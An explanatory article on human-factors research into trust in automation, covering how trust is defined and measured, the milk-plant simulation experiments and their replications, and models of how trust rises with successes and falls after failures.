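# How human trust in automation rises and falls, and how automation failures damage it

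## What does it mean to trust a machine, and how is trust measured?

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, factory controllers and programs that recommend diagnoses. A person usually remains in charge and starts, watches and adjusts the system. Engineers call this supervisory control. The supervisor must repeatedly choose whether to leave the process to the machine or take over by hand.

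Relying on automation can be a mistake, and so can rejecting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later research takes its definition of trust, describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not intervene even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

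Since the early 1990s, experimenters have tracked how people's trust in a system rises while it performs well and falls when it fails. To measure these changes, they first had to define trust.

### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to it. The agent can be a machine or another person. Someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, does not need to trust it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the task.

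Writers before Lee and See used "trust" to mean different things. Some meant an expectation that another will perform competently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in a much-cited 1995 model of trust within organisations, meant a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See organise these meanings using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, an operator who has watched a controller hold a temperature steady believes it is accurate, comes to trust it, decides to use it and switches it on.

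Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. Operators may also rely on a system they distrust when they are overloaded or badly trained, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of thirty ways of measuring trust.

Whether people rely on a machine also depends on their alternatives. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a driver who claims to trust a navigation system's rush-hour routes but stays on the usual road. In their model, the driver weighs trust in the system against everything else that bears on the decision, including confidence in his or her own reading of the traffic. Researchers call an operator's confidence in doing the task by hand "self-confidence" and measure it separately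 from trust. Using the machine also gives the operator new evidence about it, so reliance in turn affects trust.

### How much trust is the right amount?

How much trust is appropriate depends on the machine. Its reliability is the share of occasions on which it performs correctly, and calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's capabilities warrant, and distrust is less. The same moderate level of trust is therefore distrust if the machine is excellent and overtrust if it is bad.

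Misuse and disuse are the corresponding errors in behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. Disuse is rejecting automation that would help. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) gives the example of a driver who keeps control of a car although the automation would drive it more safely and efficiently.

Errors in how much people trust a machine do not always coincide with errors in how they use it. A driver whose trust is well calibrated can still misuse a navigation system. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who judges the system accurately but follows it when staying put would be better, because the driver underrates his or her own ability to find the way.

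Calibration is also hard to measure. Reliability is a percentage, while a trust rating is a mark on a line that runs from something like "not at all" to "completely". A mark at 80 does not mean that the person expects the system to be right 80 percent of the time, so comparing the two numbers cannot reveal overtrust. It is safer to test whether trust changes when capability changes. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust tracks capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

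### The milk plant

Several of the founding experiments used the same computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt it to repeat an experiment Muir and Moray published in 1996, and describes in full how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

Raw milk runs into a main vat. A pump sends it to a heater, and a three-way valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk flows back to the main vat for another pass. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping the main vat near 500 litres. If that vat runs empty, the plant shuts down. In automatic mode the pump matches its flow to the incoming milk, and in manual mode the operator types in a target. In this version, the operator always sets the heater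 by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the version that Lee and Moray used in 1992, which had two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could set to automatic or manual.

The experimenter controls how accurately the pump delivers the requested flow. In Jieun Lee's study, it delivered exactly the amount requested, 10 percent more, or an amount that varied randomly around the target. The displayed pump rate could be wrong in similar ways, so a pump that was working properly sometimes looked faulty.

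An acute failure is a temporary fault, after which the system works as before. For example, a pump might miss its target in one run and then work correctly again. A chronic failure persists, as when a pump delivers 10 percent too much in run after run. If trust recovers fully, it is well calibrated once an acute failure has passed, but it is overtrust if the failure is chronic.

The simulated plant is useful because the experimenter knows the machine's true quality and can see at every moment whether the operator is using automatic or manual control. But operators face little of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. One who trusts a faulty pump spoils some simulated milk and perhaps loses a bonus.

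### Asking people

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people the same question repeatedly. In Lee and Moray's experiment, participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Yang and colleagues did much the same with a decision aid. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, got a recommendation from an imperfect automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then marked their trust on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and the experimenters converted the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Forty trials gave 39 changes between consecutive ratings, each tied to a single success or failure of the aid.

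Yang and colleagues concede that a single question may not capture everything trust involves. Each question interrupts the task, and Kohn and colleagues warn that interruptions can change the task and worsen performance. They also found that researchers very often write their own question, which makes it hard to apply findings from one study to another.

The best-known questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe its development in a technical report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Earlier questionnaires had started from theory, so the team based theirs on how people use the word "trust". They had 120 people rate how closely 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, and a cluster analysis grouped the words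 by similarity. The team used the clusters to write 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Five are negative ("The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system") and seven are positive ("The system is dependable", "I can trust the system"). Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12.

Nobody in the studies behind the Trust in Automated Systems Survey rated a machine they had used, and the item "The system is reliable" was based on words that included "friendship" and "love". Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, object in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the developers never reported how they turned the words into statements and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019) that the survey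 skews answers toward the positive end. Scores on one item, "I am familiar with the system", presumably rise with practice even if the system performs badly.

Even so, scores on the scale do vary with how well an AI system is said to perform. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 people read about an AI system that performed either well or badly. Scores for the two versions differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the application, which is very large. However, participants read only short descriptions and had no system to use, so the study measured what they intended to do.

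A more awkward problem is that the scale combines trust and distrust into a single score. Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposites because the higher a word's rating for one, the lower its rating tended to be for the other (a correlation of −0.95 for trust in machines). But those ratings measured what words mean, and people's trust and distrust need not change together once they have seen a machine at work. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, collected ratings from 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that two dimensions fitted the answers better than one. McGrath and colleagues also found two, but could not rule out that the reversed wording of some items produced the split. If the split is real, an average over all twelve items could miss a failure that makes operators warier but leaves their confidence nearly intact.

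Muir and Moray's questionnaire is more specific to the machine being used. In Jieun Lee's version, operators mark a 100-millimetre line to rate how far they can predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, and how far they trust it overall, among other questions. A separate question covers the pump's display, so researchers can see whether a faulty gauge damages trust in the pump itself. Operators may find some of the questions hard to tell apart, since ratings of the pump's competence and its "responsibility" (whether it did the task it was designed for) correlated at 0.79.

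### Watching what people do

Researchers can measure behaviour without interrupting the operator to ask questions. They can count takeovers, add up the time spent in automatic mode or note how often the operator checks the machine's work. But none of these measures captures trust directly, because people's actions don't depend only on how much they trust the machine. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may leave a machine running because they have no attention to spare, and that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high.

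In Jieun Lee's milk plant, operators spent more time in automatic mode in runs where they reported more trust, but the correlation was only 0.31, so the two measures shared about a tenth of their variation. The correlation pools many runs from nine people, so it mixes differences between operators with changes within each operator. Three of the nine always ran the pump by hand and three others always left it in automatic, so time in automatic mode could not show how a fault affected the trust of these six.

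Eye tracking can detect doubts that never lead an operator to take over from the automation. Researchers interpret more frequent looks at the part of the screen where the automation works as a sign of lower trust, but an operator with too little to do may look just because they are bored. Rare checking is also ambiguous. It may be appropriate for a reliable machine, or it may be complacency, which means checking less than the machine's reliability warrants. Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to pair behavioural measures with ratings, which seems right because the two are only loosely related.

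### One rating at the end, or many along the way

The Jian scale has twelve questions, too many to ask after every trial, so researchers usually give it once, after the task or a long block of it. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view of trust, and most earlier researchers took it.

A questionnaire given only at the end of a session can miss a temporary loss of trust. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 80 before an acute failure. One stays at 80, while the other drops to 40 and climbs back to 78 over the next twenty trials. Their final scores are nearly the same, so the researcher concludes that the failure barely affected trust, although the second operator may have run the plant by hand for much of the session. Had the session ended just after the failure, the same questionnaire would have made that operator look like someone who had never trusted the system. Asking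 people afterwards how they felt during the session is a poor substitute for measuring trust as it changes, because they misremember.

Kohn and colleagues discuss the area under the trust curve, which summarizes trust over the whole session and so needs frequent ratings. It would reflect the second operator's dip but not the dip's shape, since ten trials at 10 points below the starting level and two trials at 50 points below it both subtract 100. To separate the size of a fall from the speed of recovery, an experimenter needs a rating just before the failure, another just after it and several more later. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three items for this kind of repeated use: "I am confident in", "I can trust" and "is reliable", each applied to the system being rated.

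The choice of instrument matters even at a single moment. Yang and colleagues assigned their participants to an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and at the end gave everyone both questionnaires. The average scores were:

| Reliability of the aid | Single rating after the last trial | Jian scale | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
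| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Trust rises with reliability on all three measures, but the big increase comes between 70 and 80 percent reliability on the single rating and between 80 and 90 percent on both questionnaires. The groups were small and people within them varied widely, so some of this difference may be chance. It may also arise because people gave the single rating straight after one trial, whereas they are more likely to judge the whole session when they fill in a questionnaire. In either case, a ten-point loss of trust in one experiment need not equal a ten-point loss in another that used a different measure.

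## How does trust grow when a system works well?

People trust a machine to some degree before they have ever used it. In an experiment for her thesis, Jieun Lee put 56 drivers with no experience of automated driving into a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. After reading a description of the car, 28 of them said they trusted it. That number rose to 34 after a practice drive, 43 after the first full drive and 47 after the second. The car made no errors during these drives. Most of the drivers who did not trust it at first came to trust it in well under an hour, which left little room for trust to grow further.

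### Trust before first use

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and grouped the factors that shape trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how risky the task seems, how busy the operator is and how confident they feel that day. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which people base on a brand's reputation or on similar products, and dynamic learned trust, which changes as they watch the system perform.

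When someone rents an automated car for the first time, her trust in it may depend on her general liking for gadgets (dispositional trust), the icy road ahead (situational trust) and the good reviews she has read (initial learned trust). Only dynamic learned trust depends on how the car then drives.

Disposition and background affect how much people trust automation, but the direction is hard to predict. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Gender does not reliably predict trust. Several surveys found men more favourable to automated cars, but in Jieun Lee's simulator women rated their trust at 73 out of 100 on average and men at 62, and she found no difference among engineering students running the milk plant. Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and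 Parasuraman, people who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire caught 53 percent of the automation's failures, while the others caught 19 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

What people hear about a system beforehand can also raise or lower their initial trust. Hergeth and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers who had learned about an automated car's limitations trusted it less at first, and Beggiato and Krems had reported a similar result in 2013. Jieun Lee could not confirm this. She told half of her drivers why the car might hand back control and gave the other half only a general description, and 14 of the 28 drivers in each group said they trusted it.

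A person's general disposition to trust matters most while they know little about the system. According to Lee and See, research on trust between people shows that this disposition matters less as a relationship develops and people gather evidence about each other.

### Muir's model

In 1994 Muir proposed an account of what that evidence is and how its role changes over time, adapted from a study of couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had argued in 1985 that trust in a partner rests first on predictability, the partner's consistent behavior. Later it rests on dependability, as one comes to see the partner as a reliable person and no longer thinks only of particular acts. Finally it rests on faith, the confidence that the partner will be caring even in situations the couple has never faced.

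Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. The milk-plant questionnaire measures predictability and dependability with questions about predicting the pump and counting on it. Another question measures faith, the expectation that the pump will cope with conditions that have not yet arisen. A new operator would first notice regularities in the pump's behaviour, then conclude that the pump itself was dependable, and finally trust it in untested situations.

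Muir also drew on the sociologist Barber, who had described trust as a set of expectations about others. Two of these, competence and responsibility, became important in the experiments. For the pump, competence means delivering the flow the operator requested, and responsibility means keeping the volume in the main vat steady. Muir expected competence to matter more.

### The order came out reversed

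Muir and Moray (1996) tested the model in two experiments with the simulated plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. The operators were engineering students, only six of them by Jieun Lee's count, who rated the pump's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. Muir and Moray used regression to find which of the first three ratings best matched overall trust at successive stages. If the operators who find the pump most predictable also trust it most, and the other two ratings match trust less closely, then trust at that stage appears to rest on predictability.

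Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. This is the reverse of the order Muir had proposed. The finding became so well known that it seems to have replaced the hypothesis in some later work. *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance* (Fox, 1996) lists the idea that users begin with "blind faith" as one of Muir's own hypotheses.

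Lee and See's plausible explanation is that couples get to know each other through their actions, whereas an operator typically reads what a machine is for before seeing it run. Muir and Moray's operators had a written description of the automation but no record of its performance, so they could base their trust only on its stated purpose. Similarly, people in a study by Nass and Moon judged the content on a television set to be better when they believed the set was a specialist one, such as one that showed only news. On this view, people base their trust on whatever information they have at the time, rather than developing it in fixed stages.

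As expected, operators in the experiments based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the pump was. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. For instance, a pump might fluctuate around its target while the vat absorbs the difference, so the plant produces as much milk as before. Good results are therefore not enough to make trust grow, because operators also judge how the machine produces them.

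### The replications

For 25 years nobody published a direct test of the reversed order. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) then reported the replication from Jieun Lee's thesis, for which she had rebuilt the milk plant. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan took part, but three let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. Each went through at least eight training sessions and had to keep his score above 80 percent before moving on. He then ran the plant four times with each of the nine combinations of pump and display.

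*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two follow-up experiments, one of them with engineering students like those in the original. The thesis also includes a version with twelve engineering students, six of them women, and ten of the twelve completed it without a crash. These studies are not independent, because the same group ran them and the thesis chapter on engineering students takes some of its statistics from the 2022 paper.

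The table shows the best predictor of overall trust at each stage. The number in brackets is the share of the variation in trust that the predictor accounted for.

| Stage | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, male students | Jieun Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | not reported | Dependability (0.90) | Dependability (0.86) |
| First training session | Faith | Dependability (0.92) | Dependability (0.71) |
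| End of training | Dependability | Dependability (0.86) | Faith (0.72) |
| Fault-free plant in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability (0.90) | Dependability (0.81) |

Dependability came first in nearly every case. Long and colleagues likewise found that dependability best predicted trust at first, and that predictability and faith became important later. They conclude that the evidence supports neither Muir's original order nor the reverse. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the 2021 study as a failed replication.

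Dependability should not take the place that faith used to have, because asking operators how far they can count on the pump is close to asking how far they trust it. Rempel and colleagues had remarked that dependability probably captures what people commonly mean by trust. If so, the high numbers in the table mostly reflect operators giving similar answers to similar questions. The driving experiment can't settle the matter either. Dependability was usually the best predictor there too, but the dependability and faith questions are worded identically in the thesis. That may be a copying error, since the drivers answered them differently.

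The rankings also have a statistical problem. In two of the four analyses of the male students, ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely correlated that the regression could hardly separate them. Nine people are very few for ranking three overlapping predictors, and Muir and Moray had fewer. Jieun Lee calculated that ten participants would be enough to detect the link between faith and early trust, but she took the strength of that link from the original study, and effects reported in small studies tend to be overestimates. I would not rely on any of these rankings, old or new.

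The finding about competence did not replicate cleanly. Responsibility predicted trust better than competence in eight of the nine versions of the plant. A plausible reason is that operators who leave the pump on automatic care more about keeping the vat at the right level than about getting each requested flow rate exactly. Consistent with this, competence was the better predictor among operators who always ran the pump by hand. But the two ratings correlate so strongly that this difference may not mean much.

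Operators in 2021 also used the automatic pump far more than the original operators did, 64 percent of the time against 12 percent. Lee and colleagues wonder whether people have become used to automation since the original study in the 1980s. If that were the whole explanation, the engineering students in the thesis should have used the pump about as much, but they used it only 27 percent of the time. Other explanations are possible. The Tsukuba students found manual control hard and told Jieun Lee that they expected the automatic pump to earn them a better score. Unlike the original operators, they got no bonus for good performance, and they came from a different country. Japanese respondents in a survey cited by Lee and See were less trusting of other people in general than Americans were, although that would, if anything, predict less use of the pump.

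The original finding that trust follows visible signs of competence more closely than output held up rather well in the 2021 study. Operators gave the pump an average trust rating of 83 when its display was accurate and 75 when the display varied at random, even though the display had no detectable effect on how much milk they pasteurised. A pump that delivered 10 percent too much lowered their scores but did not reliably lower their trust. Some operators never worked out what was wrong with the plant, so they may have reacted to the errors they could see on the screen.

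The failed replication therefore undermines the idea that trust in machines passes through a fixed sequence of stages, in either direction, but not the broader claim that people adjust their trust to what they see a machine do.

### Why early experience weighs heavily

People's early experience with a system may affect their trust more than later experience does. Fox and Boehm-Davis studied this in 1998 with a navigation aid that told drivers which roads were congested. Lee and See report that people who started with an unreliable system trusted and relied on it less, even after it improved. Trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and increased.

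Fox had published a plan two years earlier for what appears to be the same study. In each trial, drivers in a simulator come to ten forks in the road. One branch is congested, the other is clear, and the aid recommends one. For one group the aid is right 40 percent of the time in the first trial, then 60, 80 and 100 percent. A second group gets the same trials in reverse, and a third gets them in the order 60, 40, 100, 80. The aid is right 70 percent of the time overall for every group, so the groups differ only in the order of the trials.

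The order of trials can affect trust even if first impressions don't count for more than later ones. Suppose that drivers simply average everything they have seen. When the aid reaches 80 percent in the improving group, its drivers have seen trials at 40, 60 and 80 percent, which average 60. Drivers in the declining group see the same 80 percent right after a perfect trial, so their average is 90. The declining group would therefore trust an equally good aid much more, just because drivers remember earlier trials. To show that early trials count for more than later ones, an experimenter would need to find a difference in trust at the end, when both groups have seen an average of 70 percent.

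Lee and See suggest another mechanism, in which distrust perpetuates itself. People do not use a system they distrust, so they never see it work well. A small difference in initial trust can therefore become a large one. Suppose two operators at the milk plant differ by a few points in their initial trust. One switches the automatic pump on, watches it perform and trusts it more. The other runs the pump by hand and learns nothing about the automatic mode, so that operator's trust stays low even if the mode is excellent.

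This loop works only if people have to use the automation to find out how good it is. That is true of a controller that runs a pump, but much less true of a system that gives information or advice, because people can often check the advice without taking it. With Fox's navigation aid, for example, a driver who ignores the recommendation and runs into a traffic jam still learns that the aid was right. So if the published experiment followed the plan, the loop probably doesn't explain its result, and simple averaging is a better candidate.

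When a manufacturer improves an unreliable system after releasing it, people's trust will probably lag behind the improvement. Some people may never find out that the system got better if they can judge it only by using it.

### Why trust levels off

Trust in a system that works well from the start does not keep growing at the same pace. Muir and Moray reported that, with a few exceptions, their operators' trust changed very little with experience. In Jieun Lee's replication, trust in an accurate pump averaged 77.5 after the first run, 81.8 after the second, 80.3 after the third and 81.7 after the fourth, a gain of about four points that was complete by the second run. Even this small rise is uncertain, because a direct comparison of the first and fourth runs favoured a real change by about 22 to 1, but a test across all four runs favoured no change by 4 to 1.

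These operators had been through at least eight training sessions before the experiment began, so most of the growth in their trust may have come earlier. The growth is clearer in the drivers, who started without any practice. Their average trust rose significantly from the instructions to the practice drive and again to the first full drive, but not to the second.

A simple equation produces this pattern. Lee and See say that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes over time. Written in steps, the simplest equation of that kind is

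$$T_{n+1} = T_n + k\,(L - T_n)$$

where $T_n$ is trust after $n$ uses, $L$ is the level that the system's performance would support in the long run, and $k$ is the share of the remaining gap that trust closes with each use. Suppose an operator starts at 50, the system supports a level of 90, and $k$ is 0.3. The first use adds 12 points, the next adds 8.4, then 5.9 and 4.1. Each success is as good as the one before, but it adds less because it comes closer to what the operator already expects.

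The equation is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect of early experience. When $k$ is 0.3, the starting level of trust loses 30 percent of its remaining influence with each use, and only 3 percent is left after ten uses. A bad start can matter for much longer only if $k$ is much smaller or if people stop using the system and so stop updating their trust.

Two other things may flatten the curve. First, the rating scale ends at 100, so an operator who already rates a pump at 80 has little room to go higher. Second, Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, so they collected less of the evidence that could change their minds.

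Researchers do not yet know whether trust settles over months or years. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that researchers assume, from studies that typically last only hours or days, that trust converges over time. They think that on a long mission, such as a voyage into deep space, small early disturbances might instead lead to quite different levels of trust in the end.

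## How much trust does one failure cost?

In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, one wrong recommendation lowered people's trust by about four points out of 100, while one correct recommendation raised it by only one or two. Lee and Moray in 1992 and Manzey and colleagues in 2012 had already reported sharp drops in trust after a fault, but their participants met only one or two faults each, so faults were rare and unexpected. Yang and colleagues tested whether a failure still lowers trust more than a success raises it when failures are common, using aids that were wrong in as many as 12 of 40 trials.

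### Gains and losses, trial by trial

Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each trial they chose between one of these pictures and a new one, then saw the aid's recommendation and could keep or change their choice. Because there were only two pictures, they could work out whether the aid had been right once they learned whether their final answer was correct.

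The first choice, the advice and the final answer could each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Two of them almost never occurred, since they required people to drop a choice that the aid had just confirmed. The other six changed trust as follows:

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 | 1.0 |
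| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 | 4.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 | 4.6 |

Yang and colleagues compared cases that differed only in whether the advice was correct. When people were right both times, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7, about three times as much. When people were wrong both times, correct advice raised trust by 1.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.2, or 2.6 times as much.

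People's reactions to failures varied much more than their reactions to successes. The standard deviations for wrong advice are about as large as the average losses, so some participants barely reacted while others lost eight or more points of trust. The team discarded values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the table may understate how much a single error can reduce trust.

The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of these steps. A mistake by the 90 percent aid lowered trust about as much as a mistake by the 70 percent aid. People ended up trusting the worse aid less because it made more mistakes and the small losses added up. Participants' general inclination to trust machines, which they reported beforehand, also had no detectable effect on the steps, although it predicted how much they trusted the aid at the end.

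### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

The same error reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even if the decision was only partly responsible. Yang and colleagues give the example of a medical system that wrongly tells two patients they have a very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors find and remove the polyps in time. The other cannot afford the examination and develops cancer. The second patient has more reason to resent the system, even though it made the same mistake with both.

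In the experiment, people who had picked the right picture and then got wrong advice lost 3.7 points of trust if they stuck to their choice and 5.0 if they switched. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person ended up right and by 1.6 when the person ignored it and ended up wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting their mistakes.

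Initial trust may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference after wrong advice. People chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, and those who gave up a correct answer because the aid disagreed probably trusted it more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose.

In a contrast effect, people judge something by comparing it with what they have just seen. Here, they compare the advice with their own first answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right, although the final answer was right in both cases. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the person's first answer was right and by 4.2 when it was wrong, but the evidence that these two drops differ is weak.

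Yang and colleagues conclude that people are only partly rational in adjusting their trust, because both effects influence them. That seems fair for outcome bias, since people knew the aid had been wrong whether or not they had followed it. The contrast effect is easier to defend. If trust is the attitude that a machine will help you achieve your goals, you have little reason to trust an aid that is right only when you are already right. People also probably get the harder pictures wrong, so a correct recommendation on those is better evidence that the aid is good.

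### How reliable must an aid be to keep its users' trust?

If a failure costs three times what a success earns, an aid needs about three successes for every failure just to keep trust where it is. The exact break-even reliability $r$ is the one at which expected gains equal expected losses:

$$r \times \text{gain} = (1-r) \times \text{loss}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

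The break-even rate is 3.7 / (1.2 + 3.7), or about 76 percent, for people who were right both times, and 4.2 / (1.6 + 4.2), or about 72 percent, for people who were wrong both times. Trust should rise if the aid does better than this and fall if it does worse.

An earlier experiment with a different task points to nearly the same figure. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues had 30 people play quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty. The inspector decided whether to pass or examine the glass, then learned whether the light was right and rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. Everyone worked through 30 glasses with each of seven warning systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 percent. Trust tended to rise when a system was more than 70 percent accurate and to fall when it was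 less accurate. After five glasses, people already trusted the more accurate systems more, and their trust had stopped changing by about the 25th glass.

The break-even calculation assumes that every success adds a fixed amount of trust and every failure removes a fixed amount, which cannot be true near the ends of the scale. If each success adds 1.2 points and each failure removes 3.7, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would raise trust by an average of 0.71 points per trial. Someone who started at 80 would reach 100 after about 28 trials, and the next success could add nothing. An aid just below the break-even point would eventually drive trust to zero. With fixed steps, trust would not settle somewhere in the middle of the scale, although it did with the warning lights.

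Fixed steps also exaggerate the differences between aids. Over 40 trials, the 70 percent aid made eight more mistakes than the 90 percent aid (12 against 4). With fixed steps, each failure in place of a success lowers the final rating by 4.9 points, so the two groups would have finished about 39 points apart if they started level. Their final ratings differed by 25. The steps presumably shrank as trust approached the level that matched each aid's reliability.

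### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the steps change size. It keeps two running totals for each person, $a$ for good experiences with the machine and $b$ for bad ones. The person's trust rating follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution confined to values between 0 and 1. The model takes its mean as the predicted trust:

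$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $a$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $b$. Both totals start above zero because people have some trust in a machine before they use it. If $a$ starts higher than $b$, the person begins with a favourable view, and if both are large, that view is hard to change. Guo and Yang estimate the two starting totals and the two weights for each person.

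Writing $D$ for $a + b$, the change in trust after one trial is

$$\text{gain from a success} = \frac{w_s\, b}{D(D+w_s)}, \qquad \text{loss from a failure} = \frac{w_f\, a}{D(D+w_f)}$$

Suppose a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3, and an operator has $a = 16$ and $b = 4$, so trust is 0.80. A success would raise $a$ to 17 and trust to 0.81. A failure would raise $b$ to 7 and lower trust to 16/23, or 0.70. After that failure, it would take 12 successes in a row to bring trust back to 28/35, or 0.80.

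The failure in this example lowers trust about 11 times as much as a success would have raised it, although its weight is only three times as large. The rest of the imbalance comes from the operator's current level of trust. At 0.80, trust can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20, so a failure would lower it four times as much as a success would raise it even if both had the same weight. Under these formulas, when the weights are equal, a failure changes trust more than a success does if trust is above one half, and less if it is below.

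The same failure does less damage to someone with more experience. Here are three operators who all start at 0.80, again with weights of 1 and 3:

| Starting totals | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to return to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| $a=4$, $b=1$ | 0.50 | 12 |
| $a=16$, $b=4$ | 0.70 | 12 |
| $a=160$, $b=40$ | 0.79 | 12 |

The newcomer loses 30 points of trust and the veteran loses about one, but both need 12 successes to recover, because experience also shrinks the gain from each success. In this model, the size of a drop in trust is a poor guide to how long recovery will take.

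If a machine's reliability $r$ stays constant, trust in it settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With equal weights, trust settles at $r$, so trust in a 90 percent reliable aid settles at 0.90. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, it settles at 0.75. If the trust rating is read as an estimate of reliability, a person who gives failures extra weight therefore never comes to trust the machine as much as its record warrants.

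The break-even point depends on how much trust there is to lose, so it is not a fixed property of people or machines. If people weigh successes and failures equally, the break-even reliability at any moment roughly equals their current trust. People who expect a machine to be right about 70 percent of the time will then trust it more if it does better and less if it does worse. The 70 percent threshold in the glass factory may reflect what the inspectors expected at the start, so it does not by itself show that they gave failures extra weight.

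### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automated detector, right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, alerted them to possible threats. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings using data from the other 38 people, plus that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

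The predictions had a typical error of 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for an older model based on Lee and Moray's equation and 14 for another model, called OPTIMo. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the other two models, because Guo and Yang removed inputs that those models normally use, such as the operator's interventions. They also didn't test the simplest prediction, that a person's trust stays at their last rating. That prediction might be fairly accurate, since most people's ratings changed little after the early trials.

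For most people, the fitted weight was larger for a failure than for a success. This is better evidence of a real asymmetry than a comparison of average gains and losses in trust, because the formula already allows for people having more trust to lose than to gain.

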